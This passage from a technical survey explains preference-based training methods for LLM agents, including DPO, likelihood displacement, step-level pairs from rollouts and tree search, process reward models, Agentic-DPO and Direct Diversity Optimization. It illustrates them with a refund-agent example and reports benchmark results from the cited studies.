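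If the network could adjust the score of each option separately, DPO would raise the right item's score and lower the wrong item's, and the right item would always gain probability. But the two items may have similar descriptions, so that the network computes their scores from shared features. Suppose training can change only one shared number, $h$, which counts once towards the right item's score and twice towards the wrong item's, and does not affect the score for the entire order. Lowering $h$ is then the only way to favour the right item over the wrong one:

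| Policy | Right item | Wrong item | Entire order | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.693 |
| Separate scores | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.474 |
| Shared number, $h$ lowered by 1 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.474 |
| Shared number, $h$ lowered by 2 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.313 |

The second and third policies have the same loss, but one improves the agent and the other makes it refund the entire order more than half the time. With further training on this pair, the shared-number agent would refund the entire order almost every time.

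Razin and colleagues produced this effect in real models with single-word answers. They gave each model one round of SFT on the preferred answers, then applied DPO to a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. When they trained Llama-3 8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". These figures are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten prompts.

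Their theory explains why similar pairs are dangerous. It uses the network's hidden embeddings, the vectors it computes from the text so far. Let $H^+$ be the sum of these vectors over the tokens of the chosen response and $H^-$ the sum over the rejected one. The risk of displacement rises with

$$\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the two responses have similar representations, and it tends to grow with the length of the rejected response because most of these vectors point in broadly similar directions. This matters for agents because their failed attempts are often long. In tests on chat data, training on pairs that scored high on this measure lowered the probability of the chosen responses, while training on low-scoring pairs raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

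DPO can make a model less safe even when the training data look harmless. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, yet the model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found that the log-ratios of 92,900 chosen summaries kept falling as DPO training continued. In *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), the lost probability tended to concentrate on outputs that the model was already confident about. An agent might likewise fall back on a habitual action that no preference pair has marked as wrong.

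The effect also appears in agents that learn online. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) studied agents trained with GRPO, which scores each attempt relative to others at the same task. In one example, two attempts differed only in the final answer, which was "North Queensland Cowboys" in the correct attempt and "North Queensland" in the incorrect one. Penalising the incorrect attempt also lowered the probability of the text it shared with the correct one. Song and colleagues report rewards but not the probabilities of expert trajectories, so their experiments do not show how much displacement ETO causes.

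### Remedies and their costs

Displacement depends partly on which failures the data contain. Chen and Yuille (2026) prove in *Agentic-DPO* that when expert actions are paired with actions sampled from the reference policy, the average DPO update at the start of training equals the SFT update on the expert action multiplied by $\beta/2$. DPO therefore begins by imitating the expert, provided that the rejected actions are representative of everything the agent does.

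In the three-option example, this means including the entire-order refunds among the rejected actions. If the rejected actions match the agent's actual errors, with 60% refunding the entire order and 40% refunding the wrong item, the average first update raises both $h$ and the probability of refunding the right item. ETO samples its failures from the agent, which should help, but it collects only one attempt per task and then trains on the pairs three times in each round. A result that holds on average over all possible failures may not hold for such a small, fixed set.

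The usual remedy is the added SFT loss familiar from *Watch Every Step!*, written here with a weight $\alpha$. *MiroThinker* also uses it. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, compare it with DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty only when the chosen behaviour becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy. With $h_\theta$ for the log-ratio, the DPO-Positive loss for one pair is

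$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]-\lambda\max\big(0,\,-\beta\,h_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The table shows where each loss is lowest in the shared-number example:

| Loss | Right item | Wrong item | Entire order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DPO with SFT, α = 0.1 | 0.08 | below 0.01 | 0.92 |
| DPO with SFT, α = 1 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
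| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

A weak SFT term barely helps. A strong SFT term or DPO-Positive keeps the right item close to its original probability but leaves the wrong item far more likely than plain DPO does. A real network has many more ways to separate the two items, so the trade-off should be less severe in practice.

A strong SFT term also changes the character of the training. The total weight on raising the chosen behaviour's log-probability is

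$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)+\alpha$$

where $\Delta$ is the chosen log-ratio minus the rejected one. The first part is at most $\beta$ and shrinks as the agent learns the preference, while $\alpha$ stays fixed. Cho and colleagues point out that with the common settings $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, the SFT part is at least ten times as large. Chen and Yuille use an SFT weight of 0.5 and a $\beta$ of 0.008, which makes it more than 60 times as large. Most of the push towards the expert's action then comes from imitation, and the preference loss mainly adds pressure against the rejected action.

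Too much imitation can cause overfitting and move the policy far from the reference. When Cho and colleagues trained a small Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of a chat dataset, DPO with SFT pushed the chosen replies towards a probability of 100%. DPO-Positive stayed closer to the reference. However, its penalty does not require the chosen behaviour to become more likely, and in a toy task with four possible replies per prompt, some replies outside the preference pairs still gained probability.

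The benefits in ordinary benchmarks were small. The table gives scores for following instructions (IFEval) and for school mathematics (GSM8K), with one training run per setting:

| Method | IFEval, Qwen2.5 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with SFT | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

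Cho and colleagues propose Bounded DPO, which replaces the rejected reply's probability in the loss with a mixture of its probabilities under the new and reference policies. Once the rejected reply is rare, making it rarer hardly lowers the loss, so further progress has to come from making the chosen reply more likely.

Choosing better pairs may work better than changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop, but Razin and colleagues obtained higher refusal rates by training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. An agent developer might find this wasteful, since each discarded pair took a full attempt to generate. Discarding pairs of similar attempts could also remove the comparisons that best isolate a decisive action, such as two attempts that differ only in which item the agent refunds.

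### Stability over many turns

Preference training seems to work much better when the agent is already competent. Song and colleagues also tried ETO on WebShop without expert trajectories, using pairs of better and worse attempts by a Llama-2 7B Chat model that had not been trained on the task. DPO alone lowered the average reward from 17.9 to 12.5. RFT, which trains the model to imitate its own successes, raised it to 48.4, and ETO after RFT raised it further to 51.2.

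A 2025 NeurIPS workshop study, *Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies*, examined the same problem in two control tasks. One was a gridworld written as text tokens, and the other was a racing game with shared control. The study compared DPO, GRPO, GRPO with an added imitation loss, and contrastive preference optimisation (CPO). CPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and, in its usual form, adds an SFT term. (It is not the contrastive preference learning of Hejna and colleagues.)

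DPO and CPO risked making the policy worse when the data lacked valid negatives (rejected behaviour that was actually worse). They also struggled to recover several distinct good behaviours from a pretrained model. For example, a car may be able to pass an obstacle on either side. If the data mark a left pass as chosen and an equally good right pass as rejected, DPO suppresses the right pass, which the driver may need when the left side is blocked.

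Whole-trajectory pairs for language agents can have the same fault, because a failed attempt may include good actions such as a correct lookup. In the workshop study, adding the imitation loss made GRPO more robust in some multi-turn settings, so the loss can help online training too.

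## Preferences between actions at the same state

When an attempt fails, the whole-trajectory loss lowers the probability of its good actions along with the bad ones. One remedy is to compare behaviours that start from the same history. The shared steps then cancel, so only the actions after them affect the loss. Researchers use the term "step-level preference" for two different comparisons of this kind.

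### Single actions and continuations

A single-action pair consists of one history and two possible next actions. A continuation pair consists of one history and two ways of carrying on from there to the end of the task. Suppose the refund agent has read the order and the policy, and the pair concerns its choice of item at step 3:

| Comparison | Training raises | Training lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions from step 3 | Picking the broken item | Picking the other item |
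| Continuations from step 3 | Picking and refunding the broken item | Picking and refunding the other item |
| Whole attempts | All four steps of the successful attempt | All four steps of the failed attempt |

For a single-action pair in state $s$, with $h_\theta$ again standing for the log-ratio, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[h_\theta(s,a^w)-h_\theta(s,a^l)\big]\Big)$$

Both actions share the state, so $Z(s)$ cancels as it does for a chatbot. Under the best policy, $\beta$ times an action's log-ratio equals $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, so the difference between the two actions is $Q(s,a^w)-Q(s,a^l)$. This holds even when the environment responds at random, because $Q$ averages over the possible responses. *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) states as a theorem that single-action DPO recovers the best policy under the KL penalty if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with these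 $Q$ values as rewards. The server failure that taught the agent not to apologise does not have that effect here, because the apology and the confirmation occur in different states and so can never form a pair.

Continuation pairs have the same weaknesses as pairs of whole attempts, but to a lesser degree. Luck after the shared history still affects the loss, and every later action gets the same weight. Their advantage over single-action pairs is that the environment has already scored both endings, whereas single-action pairs require some other estimate of what each action is worth.

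### Rollouts along the expert's path

The best-known method that uses continuation pairs is iterative step-level process refinement (IPR), from Xiong and colleagues. After SFT, it works through the expert trajectories as follows:

1. Replay the expert's actions up to some step, then let the agent act from there to the end.
2. Estimate the value of the expert's next action and of the agent's, using five rollouts by the frozen SFT agent for each.
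3. If the expert's action scores higher by more than a set margin, and the agent's attempt also ended with a lower reward, store the two continuations as a pair.
4. Train on the sum of three losses: DPO on the continuations, DPO on whole attempts, and SFT on the successful attempts.

The rollouts determine which steps produce a pair, but the loss applies to everything that follows. The margin was 0.5 in ALFWorld, 0.1 in InterCode-SQL and 0.01 in WebShop.

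The table gives average rewards out of 100 for Llama-2 7B, using the best round for both ETO and IPR:

| Method | WebShop | InterCode-SQL | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.2 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 57.2 | 68.6 | 72.4 |
| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 74.7 |

IPR beat ETO by about four points on WebShop and InterCode-SQL, but by only two or three tasks on each ALFWorld set. It also beat ETO with three other base models, by 2.3 to 5.8 points on WebShop and InterCode-SQL.

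Removing one loss at a time shows where the improvement came from:

| Training | WebShop | InterCode-SQL | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 71.3 | 61.3 | 74.7 |
| Without whole-attempt pairs | 70.2 | 59.3 | 72.4 |
| Without continuation pairs | 66.4 | 58.0 | 70.2 |
| Without SFT | 61.8 | 31.7 | 64.9 |

The continuation pairs contributed more than the whole-attempt pairs, and removing the continuation pairs lowered the results to roughly ETO's level. The SFT loss mattered most. Without it, the agent did worse in InterCode-SQL than it had before preference training.

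The improvement took several rounds. IPR scored 63.6 in WebShop after one round, below ETO's best. It peaked at 71.3 in round four and fell to 68.1 in round five, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They report training times of 1 hour for SFT, 2.5 hours for ETO and 5.3 hours for IPR on eight A100 GPUs. The IPR time covers only three rounds, after which its score was 68.2, less than a point above ETO's, so reaching the peak took longer.

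### What a rollout measures

A rollout estimates $Q^\mu(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ when policy $\mu$ finishes the task. The theorem in *Agent Q* requires the best policy's $Q$, which may rank the actions differently.

Suppose a customer's order contains two similar mugs, and the agent can either ask which one broke or guess. A skilled agent succeeds 95% of the time after asking. The SFT agent often misreads the answer and succeeds only 45% of the time after asking. Guessing works 50% of the time for both agents. Based on rollouts by the SFT agent, guessing would rank above asking, so preference training would teach the agent not to ask. Based on rollouts by the skilled agent, asking would rank above guessing, but an SFT agent that asked would do slightly worse until it learned to read the answers.

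Rollouts by the weaker agent are still useful. If its values are exact, always taking the highest-value action does at least as well as the weaker agent. But as the policy improves, those values no longer match its own. IPR uses the SFT agent as its scorer in every round, so a later agent that had learned to read the customer's answers would still get labels that favour guessing.

### How reliable are five rollouts?

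Suppose one action leads to success 60% of the time and another 40%, and each gets five rollouts. The better action's successes and the worse action's failures both have a probability of 60%, so their total, $B$, follows a binomial distribution with ten trials. The better action has more successes exactly when $B$ is above 5:

$$P(\text{right order})=P(B>5)=0.63,\qquad P(\text{tie})=P(B=5)=0.20,\qquad P(\text{reversed})=P(B<5)=0.17$$

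More rollouts help, but slowly:

| Rollouts per action | Right order | Tie | Reversed | Share of untied pairs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 48% | 16% | 31% |
| 5 | 63% | 20% | 17% | 21% |
| 20 | 87% | 6% | 7% | 8% |

The first row may help explain why Song and colleagues got poor results when they labelled each action from a single continuation. With five rollouts, the correct order still appears almost four times as often as the wrong one, so the errors partly average out if the agent meets many similar states.

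Requiring a minimum margin between the two success rates removes most of the errors, but also most of the data. With five rollouts per action, a margin of more than 0.5, as in ALFWorld, means that one action must succeed at least three more times than the other. In the example, 18% of the pairs meet this requirement, and 93% of those have the right order. The margin matters most when two actions are equally good. If both succeed half the time, their measured success rates will differ in 75% of cases, but by more than 0.5 in only 11%. IPR stores a pair only when the expert's action scores higher, which halves both figures.

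Xiong and colleagues tested their labels in WebShop against hand-written rules that score each page by how well its products match the request. With a margin of 0.35, the rollout labels agreed with these rules for up to 82% of pairs. Agreement was highest with rollouts from Llama-2 13B, which also did best on WebShop after SFT. The rules are themselves approximate, and rewards in WebShop are graded, so this figure isn't a test of the calculation above, but it suggests that a noticeable minority of real step labels are wrong.

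### Tree search

IPR compares actions only along the expert's path. Monte Carlo tree search also tries alternatives elsewhere, and spends more rollouts on those that look promising. Each node of the tree is a state and each branch an action. The search repeats four operations:

1. Follow the most promising branches from the start to the edge of the tree.
2. Let the agent propose several actions there and add them as new branches.
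3. Continue from a new branch to the end of the task.
4. Use the final reward to update the average value of every node on the path.

"Most promising" means the highest value of

$$V(s)+\sqrt{\frac{\eta\ln N(\text{parent of }s)}{N(s)}}$$

where $V(s)$ is the average reward so far, $N$ counts visits and $\eta$ sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for branches that the search has rarely visited.

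In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran up to 30 rounds of this search per task, with five proposed actions at each expansion. They took the path with the highest final reward and paired each of its actions with the lowest-valued alternative at the same state.

Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring actions makes the effect of noise worse. If five equally good actions each succeed half the time and get one rollout each, there is a 94% chance that at least one succeeds and at least one fails. That is enough to form a pair, even though no preference is justified. The search gives some actions many more rollouts than this, but it gives the fewest to actions whose early rollouts go badly, and these are the most likely to end up as the rejected action in a pair.

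Zhai and colleagues used single-action DPO on these pairs to train a separate 1.3-billion-parameter scorer rather than the agent itself. At each step the agent samples several actions, and the scorer picks the one with the largest log-ratio. (The printed formula for this score puts the chosen action in one term and the rejected action in the other, though at test time each action is scored on its own.) Since $\beta$ times the log-ratio represents $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, and $V(s)$ is the same for all candidates, picking the largest log-ratio amounts to picking the action with the highest estimated $Q$.

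They also trained a scorer on whole-trajectory pairs, which gives an unusually direct comparison of the two kinds of label. The table shows average WebShop rewards for an agent based on the small model Phi-3-mini:

| Actions sampled per step | Scorer trained on single-action pairs | Scorer trained on whole-trajectory pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
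| 7 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

For comparison, training the same agent with ETO gave 0.53. The single-action scorer ranked 83% of unseen WebShop pairs correctly, but only 67% in HotPotQA, where the agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia and the reward is all or nothing. It still raised the HotPotQA score from 0.20 to 0.35, compared with 0.27 for ETO. Each test set had only 100 tasks, so small differences are unreliable.

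A scorer trained on Phi-3-mini's attempts also helped models whose weights the researchers could not train, raising GPT-4-turbo from 0.58 to 0.64 in WebShop. But the agent has to generate several candidate actions at every step during use, and Zhai and colleagues estimate that $n$ candidates take $n$ times the tokens.

### Agent Q

Putta and colleagues used tree search to train the agent itself. Their agent, Agent Q, books restaurant tables on the live OpenTable website, where a task takes 13.9 steps on average. On each page, the model proposes several actions, then ranks them by how useful they seem for the task. An action's final value is a weighted average of its success rate in the search and a score based on this ranking. Two actions on the same page form a preference pair if their values differ by more than a threshold.

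| Training of Llama 3 70B | Success on OpenTable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.6% |
| Imitation of 600 successful attempts (RFT) | 67.2% |
| RFT, then DPO on whole trajectories | 71.8% |
| RFT, then DPO on single actions, search values only | 75.2% |
| RFT, then DPO on single actions, search values and ranking | 81.7% |

Single-action pairs did better than whole trajectories by 9.9 points, but 6.5 of those points came from adding the model's own ranking of the actions. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of granularity, because the trajectory version lacked that ranking. GPT-4V, a model that can read screenshots, judged whether each booking had succeeded.

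In WebShop, where tasks averaged 6.8 steps, single-action pairs added only 0.9 points to whole-trajectory DPO. Putta and colleagues think outcome labels are enough to assign credit in such short tasks. The small gain fits the idea that noise from unrelated steps grows with the horizon, but the two experiments also used different base models and websites.

Search at test time had a larger effect than the choice of pairs. It raised the fully trained agent from 81.7% to 95.4%, and the RFT agent from 67.2% to 84.3%. But a search must return to an earlier page and try another action, which real websites do not always allow. Putta and colleagues warn that a searching agent may make many mistakes that are hard to reverse, especially with emails and payments. For example, a refund agent could not safely test four possible refunds on a real customer's account.

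### Scores from a process reward model

A process reward model (PRM) can score a new action in one pass, without several attempts at the task. Its training labels can come from people or from rollouts, or it can learn to score steps from outcomes alone. *RewardFlow* (2026) points out that scoring actions is harder for agents than for mathematics, because an action's worth depends on the environment and on how the action relates to a future goal. For example, whether an agent should pick a particular item depends on what the order record contained.

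Xiong and colleagues tested the saving directly. They trained a PRM on 70,000 WebShop actions with values from rollouts, then used it in place of rollouts in IPR. The table shows how many points of average reward each version gained over ETO, which uses no step values:

| Agent | Gain from IPR with PRM | Gain from IPR with rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 1.8 | 3.3 |
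| Llama-3 8B | 4.4 | 5.8 |

The PRM kept about 40% to 75% of the improvement over ETO. It worked best for Llama-3 8B, even though its training data contained none of that model's actions. Xiong and colleagues trained it on WebShop alone, so it might not transfer to other tasks.

A PRM used to make preference pairs only has to rank two actions correctly. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) makes this point about reasoning steps, since its training compares steps that follow the same text and does not need an accurate probability of success for each. If a PRM overrates every action in a state by 0.2, the pairs stay the same, but an error that favours one kind of action, such as a confidently worded one, does change them. Additional rollouts reduce random error, but rescoring the actions with the same PRM does not remove this bias.

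An agent may reason badly and still reach the right answer. A rollout then gives the bad step full credit, but a PRM can detect the flaw. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a PRM this way for agents that answer questions by searching documents. It builds a tree and values each step by combining the quality of the final answer with the PRM's assessment, so a flawed step can score lower than a sound one even if both led to the right answer. Steps that share a parent in the tree form a pair if their values differ by more than a threshold. Similarly, a PRM could mark down the refund agent's step of skipping the policy check, even though the agent got lucky, but only if it had been trained to treat the check as important.

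The opposite concern is that the process reward model (PRM) may be wrong. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore uses a PRM only to propose preference pairs, which rollouts must then confirm.

### Agentic-DPO

Rollouts, tree search and PRMs all spend effort on finding out which action is better. Agentic-DPO, which Chen and Yuille published in July 2026, does without this. It assumes that the expert's action is better than any different action the agent would have taken in the same state. The method has five steps:

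1. Train the agent on expert trajectories with SFT, and freeze a copy as the reference policy.
2. At a sample of the expert's states, let the current agent propose four next actions, without carrying any of them out.
3. Discard proposals that the software cannot parse, and those equivalent to the expert's action. Two actions are equivalent if they express the same decision, such as the same tool with the same arguments.
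4. Pair the expert's action with the remaining proposal that the agent considers most likely. If nothing remains, skip this state.
5. Train on the DPO loss plus an SFT loss, then return to step 2 with the updated agent. The main experiments use five rounds.

The method keeps the expert's histories fixed but changes the rejected actions, so it is offline in its use of the environment and semi-online in the behaviour it compares.

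Refreshing the rejected actions focuses training on decisions the agent still gets wrong. If the refund agent picks the right item half the time at its third step, there is a 94% chance that at least one of four proposals picks the wrong one. Once it is right 90% of the time, that chance falls to 34%. Lookups that the agent always gets right produce no pairs.

Chen and Yuille also adjust the loss for length, dividing $\beta$ by the square root of the number of tokens in the longer action. A pair whose longer action has 64 tokens therefore gets one eighth of the full $\beta$. Without this adjustment, long replies to customers would outweigh short tool calls.

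A text action contains both a decision and a format, and DPO does not separate a preference for one from a preference for the other. Chen and Yuille therefore present the same decision in several ways. One version writes the tool call in a different syntax, another renames the tools, and a third does both. For example, a tool called "find_user_id_by_name_zip" becomes "lookup_customer_by_name_zip" in the instructions and in both actions of the pair. Other versions insert a wrong tool call and an error message into the history before the expert's action, to train the agent to recover from mistakes as well.

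### Results against SFT and ETO

Chen and Yuille trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes. The table gives averages over three random seeds. StableToolBench results are for tasks with altered tool names, instructions or descriptions, and Mind2Web results are the share of single steps the agent got right.

| Model | Method | StableToolBench, altered | τ-bench retail | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
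| 2B | SFT | 52.3% | 18.0% | 35.4% |
| 2B | SFT with varied formats | 81.1% | 22.1% | 42.1% |
| 2B | ETO | 81.3% | 28.5% | 48.5% |
| 2B | Agentic-DPO | 85.5% | 35.2% | 52.3% |
| 4B | SFT | 60.5% | 20.4% | 38.6% |
| 4B | SFT with varied formats | 77.0% | 26.5% | 46.1% |
| 4B | ETO | 85.1% | 32.6% | 50.5% |
| 4B | Agentic-DPO | 89.4% | 38.5% | 54.5% |
| 9B | SFT | 74.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% |
| 9B | SFT with varied formats | 90.1% | 23.8% | 52.4% |
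| 9B | ETO | 91.1% | 20.9% | 56.8% |
| 9B | Agentic-DPO | 92.0% | 41.4% | 64.4% |

Agentic-DPO did best in every column at every size. On StableToolBench, though, most of the improvement over plain SFT came from the varied formats, which SFT can also use. The τ-bench results are more convincing evidence for the preference pairs. At 9B, varied formats raised SFT's score by only 2 points, and the full method raised it by another 18, to about the level of online GRPO. τ-bench also scores completed tasks, whereas Mind2Web's step-by-step scoring favours any method that copies the recorded actions.

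On τ-bench at 9B, ETO had a standard deviation of 11.8 points over the three seeds, versus 3.5 for Agentic-DPO. Chen and Yuille attribute this to the high variance of learning from whole trajectories. That cannot be the full explanation, because ETO's standard deviation was only about 2 points at 2B and 4B. With three seeds, one bad run could produce most of the spread, so ETO's 20.9% average at 9B is a weak basis for estimating the gap between the two methods.

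### What keeps Agentic-DPO stable

The next table shows what happened on StableToolBench when Chen and Yuille removed parts of the method from the 2B model:

| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full Agentic-DPO | 90.9% | 85.5% |
| Without varied action formats | 88.5% | 75.3% |
| Without inserted mistakes | 89.2% | 78.5% |
| Without either | 88.0% | 76.6% |
| Without SFT loss during preference training | 72.5% | 68.2% |
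| Without SFT warm-up | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SFT with varied formats, no preference pairs | 83.4% | 81.1% |

Without the SFT warm-up, the agent's outputs drifted from the required format until the software rejected every one. The agent scored 0% because it failed to write valid actions, so the score does not measure its ability to choose between them. A Gemma model with 4 billion parameters failed in the same way.

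When Chen and Yuille kept the warm-up but dropped the SFT loss from preference training, the agent scored 72.5%, below the 83.4% that SFT with varied formats achieved without any preference pairs. In InterCode-SQL, dropping the SFT loss from IPR also made the agent worse than imitation alone. In both cases, step-level DPO helped only when combined with continued imitation. Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause, since two actions after the same history are often similar.

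Chen and Yuille extend their proof about the first update to the case where the rejected action is the agent's most probable mistake. They show that a small step on the combined loss still makes the expert's action more likely. However, the proof assumes that each action has its own adjustable score, so it does not cover displacement through shared features.

The number of proposals per state and the number of training rounds mattered less. Sampling two to four proposals worked better than one, but more than four added little. The 2B model improved over several rounds and then began to overfit, while the 9B model did best after one. Agentic-DPO trained on a quarter of the expert trajectories matched SFT with varied formats trained on all of them.

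### States the expert never visited

Agentic-DPO compares actions only in states from expert trajectories, as Chen and Yuille acknowledge. If an agent departs from the expert's path at 10% of steps, it has a 35% chance of still being on it after ten steps. It therefore makes many of its later decisions in states that have no preference pairs. For example, if the refund agent opens the wrong customer's order, no expert trajectory shows how to recover.

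The histories with inserted mistakes help somewhat. But the inserted mistake is a tool call picked from those available in the task, followed by an error message, and it may look nothing like the agent's own mistakes. Many real mistakes produce no error message. For example, if the agent requests the wrong order, the shop's system displays it without an error.

IPR's continuations go further from the expert's path, but only on the rejected side of each preference pair. The agent learns to avoid what it did after a mistake without seeing a better response to the same situation. Tree search can provide a better response because it tries several actions in states the agent reached by itself.

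### When the rejected action was also right

Agentic-DPO treats the agent's action as the rejected one if it differs from the expert's, without checking whether it is wrong. For example, if the expert reads the order first and the agent would read the refund policy first, the agent's action is rejected even though both lead to the same result. Replies to customers are harder to compare, because two differently worded questions can serve the same purpose, and comparing tool names and arguments cannot show this.

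How much harm this does depends on the expert data. If experts read the order first in half of the trajectories and the policy first in the other half, the preferences roughly cancel. If they always read the order first, the agent will learn to do the same, which does no harm as long as the order system works. When that system is down, the agent may have lost the habit of reading the policy first, which would have let it make progress. Rollouts would usually prevent this, since a pair of equally good actions rarely passes a margin of 0.5, but the method's main attraction is that it avoids rollouts.

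In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) try alternative actions at the same state and keep every one that works. They start from a successful attempt, restore the environment to an intermediate state, and ask a larger expert model for different actions. The expert then finishes the task after each action, and the environment labels each resulting branch as a success or failure.

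Pairs with one successful and one failed branch use the ordinary DPO loss. For two successful branches, the method sets a target for how the agent should divide its probability. Let $q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the reference policy's probabilities, rescaled to sum to one over the successful branches. The target is

$$q(j)=\frac{q_{\mathrm{ref}}(j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{k}q_{\mathrm{ref}}(k)^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha=1$, the successful branches keep their original proportions, and with $\alpha=0$ they all become equally likely. Ko and colleagues use 0.5. For two successful branches $u$ and $v$, the loss replaces DPO's certain preference with the probability

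$$p^*=\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{q(u)}{q(v)}-\log\frac{q_{\mathrm{ref}}(u)}{q_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)}\right]\right)$$

Suppose the reference agent reads the order first four times as often as it reads the policy first, and both approaches work. With $\alpha=0.5$, the target ratio is the square root of 4, or 2, so the shares go from 80% and 20% to 67% and 33%. With $\beta=0.5$, $p^*$ is 0.41, and the loss is lowest when the agent reads the order first twice as often as the policy first. If ordinary DPO treated the order-first branch as chosen and the policy-first branch as rejected, it would keep pushing the probability of the rejected branch towards zero.

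### Results of Direct Diversity Optimization

Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, with a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model as the expert. Besides WebShop, they used BabyAI, which involves moving through rooms and handling objects, and BabaIsAI, a puzzle game in which the agent can change the rules. In the table, variety is the number of distinct successful strategies divided by the number of attempts:

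| Training | BabyAI success | BabaIsAI success | WebShop success | Average success | Average variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 82% | 90% | 26% | 66% | 0.36 |
| DPO on the same branches | 84% | 94% | 26% | 68% | 0.31 |
| Direct Diversity Optimization | 92% | 99% | 36% | 76% | 0.40 |

DPO raised success slightly but reduced variety, while Direct Diversity Optimization raised both. The variety score partly reflects success, since an agent that succeeds more often has more chances to show a new strategy. Dividing average variety by average success gives about 0.55 for SFT, 0.46 for DPO and 0.53 for Direct Diversity Optimization. On this rough measure, Direct Diversity Optimization mainly preserved the SFT agent's variety, whereas DPO lost some of it.

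The variety had some practical use. In BabyAI, Ko and colleagues took successful attempts, replaced one action midway with another valid one, and let the agent continue. Agents trained with their method recovered 75.2% of the time, compared with 69.7% for DPO. Making the DPO agent's choices more random restored nearly all the variety, with a score of 0.39, but left its success rate at 67%.

The same experiments contain a useful test of same-state data. Ko and colleagues also trained on pairs from separately sampled attempts at the same task:

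| Loss | Data | BabyAI success | BabaIsAI success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Separate attempts | 76% | 78% |
| DPO | Branches from shared states | 84% | 94% |
| Direct Diversity Optimization | Separate attempts | 87% | 83% |
| Direct Diversity Optimization | Branches from shared states | 92% | 99% |

DPO on pairs from separate attempts left the agent worse than SFT had. Part of the reason may be that most of these pairs compared early decisions, which alone may teach an agent little about how to finish. Separate attempts soon diverge, so 79% of the pairs came from the first fifth of the trajectory. When the researchers deliberately restored states, 56% of pairs came from the second half.

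An intermediate $\alpha$ worked best. In BabyAI, success was 92% with $\alpha=0.5$, 90% with $\alpha=1$ and 87% with $\alpha=0$. Making all successful branches equally likely may go too far because only the expert has shown that they succeed. The 1.7-billion-parameter agent may fail on a branch that the 122-billion-parameter expert can finish, and the reference probabilities partly reflect what the agent does well.

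The method needs an environment that can return to an exact earlier state and give the same results each time. Ko and colleagues exclude random environments and actions with irreversible effects, which rules out a live shop. They suggest using learned simulators, or searching stored logs for similar situations in which agents acted differently. A shop with many past refunds might have such logs, but because the situations would only be similar, some of the difference in outcome could come from the customer or the order instead of the action.

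## Preferences over decisive steps and groups of actions

IPR and Agentic-DPO search for better actions along the expert's path. They give little help to an agent that has already left this path, and many of their preference pairs concern steps that hardly affect the result. Critical Step Optimization (CSO), published in February 2026, starts from the agent's own failed attempts and searches for steps where a different action would have led to success. Hierarchical preference learning (HPL) compares groups of several actions, because some actions are only useful in combination.

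### How Critical Step Optimization works

*Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* builds its preference pairs as follows:

1. Let the agent attempt the training tasks and keep only the failed attempts.
2. At each step of a failed attempt, ask a stronger model for five alternative actions.
3. Have a PRM score the agent's action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. The step becomes a candidate if the agent's action scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
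4. Replace the agent's action with each high-scoring alternative in turn, and let the agent finish the task.
5. If the attempt now succeeds, store a pair with the alternative as chosen and the agent's original action as rejected.
6. Train on these single-action pairs with DPO. A further round starts from the updated agent's failures.

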